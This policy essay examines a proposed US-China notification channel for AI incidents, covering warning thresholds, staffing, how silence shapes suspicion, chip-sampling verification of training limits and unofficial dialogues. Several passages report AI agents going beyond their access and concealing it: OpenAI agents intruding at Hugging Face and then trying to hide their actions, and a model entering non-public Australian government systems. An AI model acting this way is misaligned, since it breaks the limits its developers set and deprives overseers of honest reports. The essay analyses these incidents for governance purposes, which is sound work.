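China wants an international organisation to help set the rules for AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as a way to share AI's benefits as well as manage its risks, and stresses every country's right to develop the technology. At the Shanghai conference a year later, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

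The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States opposed centralised international control of the technology. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

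China and the United States each favour international arrangements for AI that suit their own interests. An organisation based in Shanghai would give China more influence over standards, while the United States has the strongest AI companies and so the least to gain from outside rules. Their disagreement matters a great deal for a treaty but much less for a warning line, because two governments can exchange messages without creating a regulator. Other countries could then join the line or copy it. George Chen of The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

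Nuclear power offers an encouraging example. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others early about a nuclear accident whose radiation could harm people across a border. The convention did not create a world regulator for reactors, and countries with very different views on nuclear power joined it.

### What the incident channel would do

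In New York in September 2026, Bessent proposed that the two governments warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. US Trade Representative Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, confirmed only that AI had come up.

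Trump and Xi endorsed a channel later that week, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it, so officials had apparently settled little beyond the idea.

Bessent's speech of 10 November was more precise about what a warning would cover. Either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models", according to the summary of the Treasury's published text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted from the same text in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation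 and competition* (2026).

The September version depends on what an incident threatens, while the November version depends on whose model caused it, so the two can lead to different results. If criminals downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American hospital, the attack could well be a national security event, but Beijing may not consider it an incident involving a Chinese model, and might know nothing about it.

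In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that personal records were exposed. An American model caused the incident, which did not threaten China's security. Chinese officials might still want to know about it, because a similar agent could enter a Chinese system.

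Bessent's own example, which he gave to Axios, was that Moonshot's model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He said this helped Beijing see how powerful the technology was. Under the November wording, China would have to warn the United States about the incident, even though China was also the victim. Its officials would be unlikely to want to draw American attention to the data.

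The 1986 convention suggests a workable threshold, because its test is whether harm could cross a border, regardless of intent. A similar rule for AI might require a government to warn the other when a model has acted outside its developer's control and could reach systems in the other country. This rule would cover the Australian case and exclude most ordinary crime. It would not cover a sudden discovery that a released model can help people make weapons, so such discoveries would need a separate rule.

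EconoTimes reports that neither government has announced who will staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning should do. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the dialogue, would be an awkward choice because it does not investigate intrusions. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security know more about hacking, but each would suspect the other of using the channel to spy. CISA and CNCERT, the two countries' civilian cyber defence bodies, look more suitable, although CNCERT published China's technical evidence against the NSA in the National Time Service Center case.

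A warning could also cause problems if the recipient doesn't know how to respond. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria and an understanding of what should follow, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A useful first message would therefore list the affected systems, the signs by which defenders can recognise the agents, and the steps the developer is taking to stop them. The recipient would confirm that it had read the message and name a contact for technical questions.

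### Would it have worked for Hugging Face?

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of a duty to warn the other government, because it was serious, nobody had ordered it, and no Chinese model or engineer helped cause it. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part and then tried to hide what they had done. Bessent's November wording would have required Washington to warn Beijing. Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, so China had a practical interest in knowing whether the agents had reached those files.

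Washington could have sent a warning at several points:

| Moment | Possible message | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discovers an intruder | Someone has entered a site that Chinese developers use | Investigators may not yet know that AI was involved, and might suspect Chinese hackers |
| OpenAI recognises its own agents | American agents acted without orders, and these signs identify them | OpenAI must first tell the US government about an embarrassing failure |
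| OpenAI has stopped the agents | The immediate danger is over | The message comes too late to protect anyone, but can still prevent a misunderstanding |
| The story becomes public | Little that is new | Beijing learns of the incident from the press |

The best time for a warning would have been when OpenAI recognised its agents, even if it could not yet explain everything they had done. An early warning is likely to contain mistakes, so both sides would need to expect corrections and not treat the first version as a lie.

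China could easily have turned the warning into a new accusation against the United States. Chinese state media compared the intrusion to The Terminator once it was public, and an official American notice would have given them stronger material for criticism. The timing was also poor because Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic that same month, and a Chinese spokesperson could have responded by publishing Washington's admission that American AI agents had escaped.

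Beijing would face the same risk. If agents running on Kimi K3 had broken into an American company and China had reported it, Bessent would have had a documented example for his speeches about dangerous Chinese models, which now lack one. Chinese officials could foresee this and decide not to report the break-in.

The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing that a notice is not an admission of fault and that the recipient will keep it confidential for a fixed period. Neither promise would be enforceable, but a government that published the other's notice would probably not receive another, so both would have some reason to keep notices confidential.

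A working channel would also change what silence means. Suppose that Chinese investigators trace an intrusion at a bank to American AI agents, and at first see a 30 per cent chance that the US government ordered it. They expect Washington to send a warning after 70 per cent of accidents. It might also send a false one as cover for 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to

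(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.52 ≈ 6 per cent

If none arrives, the chance rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56 per cent

These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect. Chinese investigators would learn nothing from American silence if there were no channel, but once one existed they could take silence as a sign of guilt, even if Washington said nothing only because the company hadn't told it about the accident. If Beijing knew that Washington would hear about only 20 per cent of accidents in time to warn of them, silence would raise its suspicion from 30 to about 33 per cent, but a warning would lower it only to about 18 per cent. The channel's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how quickly companies report accidents to their own governments.

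### Forms of cooperation, from warnings to verified limits

| Form | What each side reveals | Trust required | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of incidents | That something went wrong, and roughly what | Little, though the sender must expect some discretion | Late warnings, silence, publicity |
| Comparing evaluation methods | How it tests models, but not necessarily how they scored | Some, because tests can contain dangerous knowledge | Talks too general to be useful |
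| Joint safety research | Methods, staff and sometimes code | More, because results may also improve a rival's models | Theft, or political pressure on the researchers |
| Verified limits | Where AI chips are and what they are doing | Less faith in promises, but confidence in inspectors and their equipment | Hidden chips, or spying by inspectors |

Sun Chenghao's best argument for notification, quoted by Lim and Kok, is that it doesn't need "strategic mutual trust", only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, says in Xiao and colleagues that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. A communication line would be worth having even if it only corrected that mistake.

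Comparing evaluation methods would settle some arguments about fairness, such as whether CAISI should test American models with their online filters but GLM-5.2 without any. The two governments could use harmless sample tasks to agree on how to report such differences, how many attempts to give a model and what counts as a refusal. Sharing real tests of what models know about biological weapons would be riskier, because an expert can learn from the questions which steps matter, and the scores show what a country's models can do.

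Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui, Lara Thurnherr and colleagues examined these dangers in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They asked whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or let someone do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. They considered shared protocols and research on verification promising areas for cooperation, and were more wary of work on evaluations and shared infrastructure.

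Verified limits would reveal more than anything else in the table, but research on how to verify them need not reveal much, because two teams can study how to inspect a data centre without opening a real one. They could build a test device, let each side try to cheat it and publish the results. This could give their governments an option they lack today, and neither country would have given up much if the work failed.

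### Could anyone verify a limit on AI?

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed one way for inspectors to check developers' AI training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would later check that the records from a random sample of chips matched the log.

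The arithmetic of sampling is encouraging. If a fraction *f* of a country's declared chips has done forbidden work and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, which would be 1 per cent of a fleet of 200,000. Inspectors would need to check 299 chips in that fleet for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. The number to check would hardly change for a fleet of two million if 1 per cent of the chips were still being used to cheat. If only 0.1 per cent were, inspectors would need to check 2,995.

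All of this assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that nobody can forge the records. A smuggled chip would never enter the sample. American export controls limit how many chips Chinese buyers can get, but they also give those buyers a reason to hide chips, which may make a future count harder. A limit on large training runs would also not stop lawfully trained agents from misbehaving, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

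In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. An inspector who used several methods could catch cheating that a single method missed. But engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the technologies.

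Built-in features would also raise the concerns behind the dispute over Nvidia's H20, because a chip that reports its activities to an American inspector is close to what Beijing said it feared. A separate device would be easier to accept if both countries had designed it, examined it and tried to break it. Washington would need the same assurance before it let a Chinese-made monitor into an American data centre.

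Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Often no level of access meets both conditions. AI data centres are hard to inspect this way because they hold model weights and customers' data, and because armies and ordinary businesses may use the same machines. Better equipment could help by showing inspectors only whether a chip complied with the rules. Neither government currently trusts such equipment, and Trump does not want a limit that it could be used to enforce.

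### Four objections

One worry about cooperation is that Americans would teach a rival how to build better AI. This is a serious objection to sharing code, detailed safety methods or dangerous tests, but a weak one to warning the other government that an AI agent has escaped. Some former American officials see the exchange of information as an advantage. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, once the export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". Chu also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read such remarks too, and promoting the talks in Washington as a source of intelligence gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats who have nothing useful to share.

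A second group of critics expects Beijing to offer safety talks in return for weaker chip controls. This is a real risk because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations. So far Washington has resisted. Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, and the Commerce Department tightened them in November. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary raises the opposite concern, that American negotiators will use the distillation charge to win concessions on market access and data. Neither kind of bargaining would justify delaying a warning. The governments could prevent such delays by promising to send warnings whatever happens to trade, and by assigning the task to people who do not negotiate tariffs.

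Russia and the United States have shown that governments can keep exchanging technical notices even when relations are very bad. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 2023, while fighting in Ukraine, Russia suspended its last major nuclear treaty with Washington but said it would still give notice of certain missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

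Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a much worse record. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Calls also went unanswered for hours in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

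These failures were more political than technical. Chinese officials may not dare to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, and Beijing sometimes refuses contact to show its anger. Some Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage reckless driving, because they think the lines make American patrols near China less risky. That argument is weaker for AI, since nobody wants AI agents to escape. Written notices would also help, because the recipient doesn't have to answer at once. China sometimes sends such notices, and it gave Washington some advance warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

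Governments can also use a communication line to make the accusations it is meant to help them avoid. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a channel it had set up with Moscow for cyber incidents to complain about Russian interference in the American election. Routine messages, such as monthly tests and notices of planned exercises, would make the two governments less likely to use the AI line for protests, and would show whether anyone was reading the messages.

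The most practical objection to the channel is that the companies have no announced role in it. OpenAI knew about its agents before Beijing could have, and Anthropic, not a government, found the GTG-1002 operation. American reviews of new models are voluntary, according to Bessent, so Washington often depends on what a developer chooses to disclose. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question was whether the two sides would use the mechanism effectively.

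Existing reporting laws don't fill the gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the reports go to the state's emergency office, which doesn't handle relations with China. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure only an hour to report a serious network incident, but these rules cover the victims of attacks and would not necessarily require a developer to report that its own agent had escaped. Before the September talks, American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, Stanciuc reports, citing Nikkei. Requiring developers to report incidents to their own government within a day would be less ambitious but more useful to the channel.

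### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Scholars and retired officials have kept talking through periods when their governments did not. These meetings are called Track 2 dialogues, because official diplomacy is Track 1. According to Xiao and colleagues, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, including during the 2025 gap in official talks, and have released three reports on terminology.

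The glossary that came out of these meetings addresses a problem the governments still have. In September they could not agree on whether their forum should discuss AI or "super intelligence", and the difference between safety and security matters more than that one. If the incident channel opens, an agreed translation of "loss of control" could save an hour of confusion during the first serious incident.

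Scientists have reached more substantive agreements than governments have. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, help people build weapons of mass destruction or deceive its developers. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research published in May 2025.

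It is hard to show that these expert talks changed policy. Experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima, but officials in both countries could have reached the same conclusion without them. The participants also believe in dialogue, and they don't have to enforce the red lines they agree to. Their meetings are more useful for testing ideas that officials can't yet take up. For example, a joint team could run the Hugging Face case as an exercise, with Americans and Chinese each playing the government that has to send the warning, before either country needs to send a real one.
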